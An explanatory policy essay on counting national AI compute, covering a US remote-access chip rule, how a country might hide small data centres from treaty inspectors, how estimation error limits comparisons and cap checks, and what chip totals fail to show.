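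Both have drawn objections to their substance. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an American think tank, argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly and so would leave some rented compute outside the law. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the definition of linked data centres as the main points for industry to comment on, and considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of past deployments open to challenge. An operator might also struggle to find out who really owns a customer. A Chinese company could rent through a firm in a third country with an obscure parent company, and the licence duty applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the use.

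Others object to how the government made the rule. BIS issued it as an "interim final rule", so it took effect before the public could comment, and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This doesn't make the rule wrong, but rushed rules often change. The government stopped enforcing the previous attempt at a worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, after four months, following protests from companies and allies.

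### Could a country hide a data centre?

An agreement that limited each country's AI compute would give the parties a reason to hide some of it. Compute would be easiest to hide at sites below about 5 to 10 MW, which *How to Catch a GPU* gives as the practical limit for satellite detection.

Building a large data centre underground would hide the building but not its heat, which has to be released somewhere. It might be easier to hide the data centre next to a steelworks or a power station, where cooling towers and heavy power lines attract no attention. Thermal images would also be less useful there, as would electricity records unless inspectors could compare them with the steelworks' output.

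Suppose a country wants to hide 100,000 H100e. With B300s, that takes about 90 MW of IT power. On one site it would be well above the detection limit. Split into 5 MW sites, it would need 18 of them, each near the bottom of the range. If each hidden site had a 10% chance of discovery in a year, and the chances were independent, the chance that inspectors would find at least one is:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85, or 85%

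If each site has a 2% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one of the 18 falls to 30%. Both per-site percentages are invented, and the real ones would depend on how many images, informants and electricity records the inspectors had. The chances probably aren't independent either. If one worker or supplier knew about all 18 sites, a single leak could expose the whole programme, and a good concealment method could protect every site at once.

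The other way to detect a hidden programme is to track the chips. The 100,000 H100e would take nearly 40,000 B300s, which the manufacturer would have sold to somebody. But that amount is under 6% of the compute that ChinaTalk places inside China, and the uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate is many times larger than the hidden amount. Chip counts would reveal a diversion of that size only if manufacturers kept records by serial number and gave inspectors access to them.

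Inspectors' work would be easier if each party had to declare every site above an agreed size. Any undeclared site above that size would be a violation in itself, and an inspector could prove it from a photograph and an electricity bill without estimating how many chips it held. Open sources such as Epoch AI's census would then be most useful for checking that the declarations were complete.

Inspections would add chip counts, because an inspector inside a hall can read the model and serial number of an accelerator and compare a random sample of racks with the declaration. Power meters would provide a further check. The parties would have to accept some loss of secrecy, which would be a particular problem at military sites. Inspectors can also visit only the sites they know about, so small undeclared sites would remain the main weakness of any cap on the national total.

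### How much error each use can tolerate

Whether an error in the total matters depends on the decision being made. Suppose a census estimates that one country has 8 million H100e and another has 1 million, and either estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. In the worst case for the ranking, the larger country has 4 million and the smaller one has 2 million, so the order stays the same.

Suppose a treaty caps each party at 10 million H100e and treats anything more than 10% over as a violation. If a census with the same error estimates that a country has 10 million, the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 20 million. Inspectors could be sure of compliance only if the estimate were 5.5 million or less, and sure of a violation only if it were above 22 million. They couldn't tell from an estimate between those figures whether the country had complied.

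If each estimate can be wrong by a factor of *f* in either direction, the estimates are certain to put two quantities in the right order only when the larger is more than *f*² times the smaller. If *f* is two, the larger must be more than four times the smaller.

| Comparison | Ratio | Reliable with errors of a factor of two? |
|---|---|---|
| Country with eight times another's compute | 8 | Yes |
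| United States and China (72% and 10% of the world total) | 7.2 | Yes |
| China and the EU (15% and under 5%) | over 3 | Not certain |
| Party at its cap and party 10% over it | 1.1 | No |

Telling a party at its cap from one that is 10% over would require *f*² to be below 1.1, so the error could be no more than about 5%. Epoch AI expects only 80% of its estimates of even a single site's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and its compute estimates are less certain.

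Errors in the estimates for individual sites partly cancel when a country has many sites. If it had 100 equal sites and each estimate had an independent error of around 30%, the error in the total would be around 30% ÷ √100, or 3%, which is good enough for the treaty. But the most serious errors aren't independent. If analysts assume the wrong generation of chip, their estimates will be wrong in the same direction at many sites, and missing sites always make the total too low. Inspections could correct the chip assumptions, and missing sites would then be the main reason to doubt a total.

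An error that affects every country's total does less harm when comparing two countries than when checking one country's total against a fixed cap. If analysts overestimate the computing power of every B300 by 20%, both countries' totals rise and their ranking probably stays the same, but a country below the cap could appear to exceed it.

Negotiators could avoid some of this by limiting something easier to see. A ban on new sites above 100 MW would be much easier to check than a cap in H100e, because construction is visible for months. But owners could still add compute by putting better chips in existing buildings. For example, a planned Google building in Omaha could have ten times the compute of the first one there while using the same power.

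### What the chips are doing

Even an accurate total wouldn't show how owners use their chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100e provides 72 million H100e-hours in 30 days, about 26 times the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. The count would be the same whether the owner used that time for one very large training run, dozens of smaller ones, or answering customers' questions.

The total also does not show who benefits. If a foreign company uses all the chips in its Ardenian data centre to serve customers in other countries, Ardenian researchers may have no more computing than they did before it opened. The ministry that plans public computing needs to know how many chip-hours local users can get, and at what price.

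Two countries with equal totals in H100e could also get very different results if one had better networks and software. The total is even less useful for judging how dangerous a country's models are, since a small cluster can be enough to build a dangerous narrow model. A regulator can use compute to decide where to look first, but it has to test the models to find out what they can do.

### Efficiency and distributed training

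One argument against national totals is that as algorithms improve, a fixed cap on compute allows more and more capable models. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a country that stayed under a cap of 1 million H100e could do after three years what had once required 8 million.

This is a good argument against a fixed cap, which the parties would have to lower regularly, but a weaker one against measuring compute at all. Once an improvement spreads, it helps everyone, and the country with eight times as many chips can still run eight times as many experiments or serve eight times as many users. Better algorithms change the ranking only if one country keeps them secret, which could happen for a while without a census detecting it.

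Distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over several sites, weakens any rule that applies to single sites above a certain size. It affects a national total less, because the sum is the same whether or not the sites work together, provided the census has found them all. If developers moved to many small sites, the total would become more useful than the size of the largest site, but it would also become less reliable because the census would probably miss more capacity.

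One response is the November rule's definition of linked data centres, which counts facilities together if their networks let them share work, however far apart they are. Epoch AI instead defines a site by distance and ownership. A census meant for regulation should probably record both groupings, although outsiders will rarely know which sites are linked. National borders add a further difficulty, because a developer that spread a run over Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia would use only a small part of each country's total, and the three governments would have to compare operators' records to notice the run.
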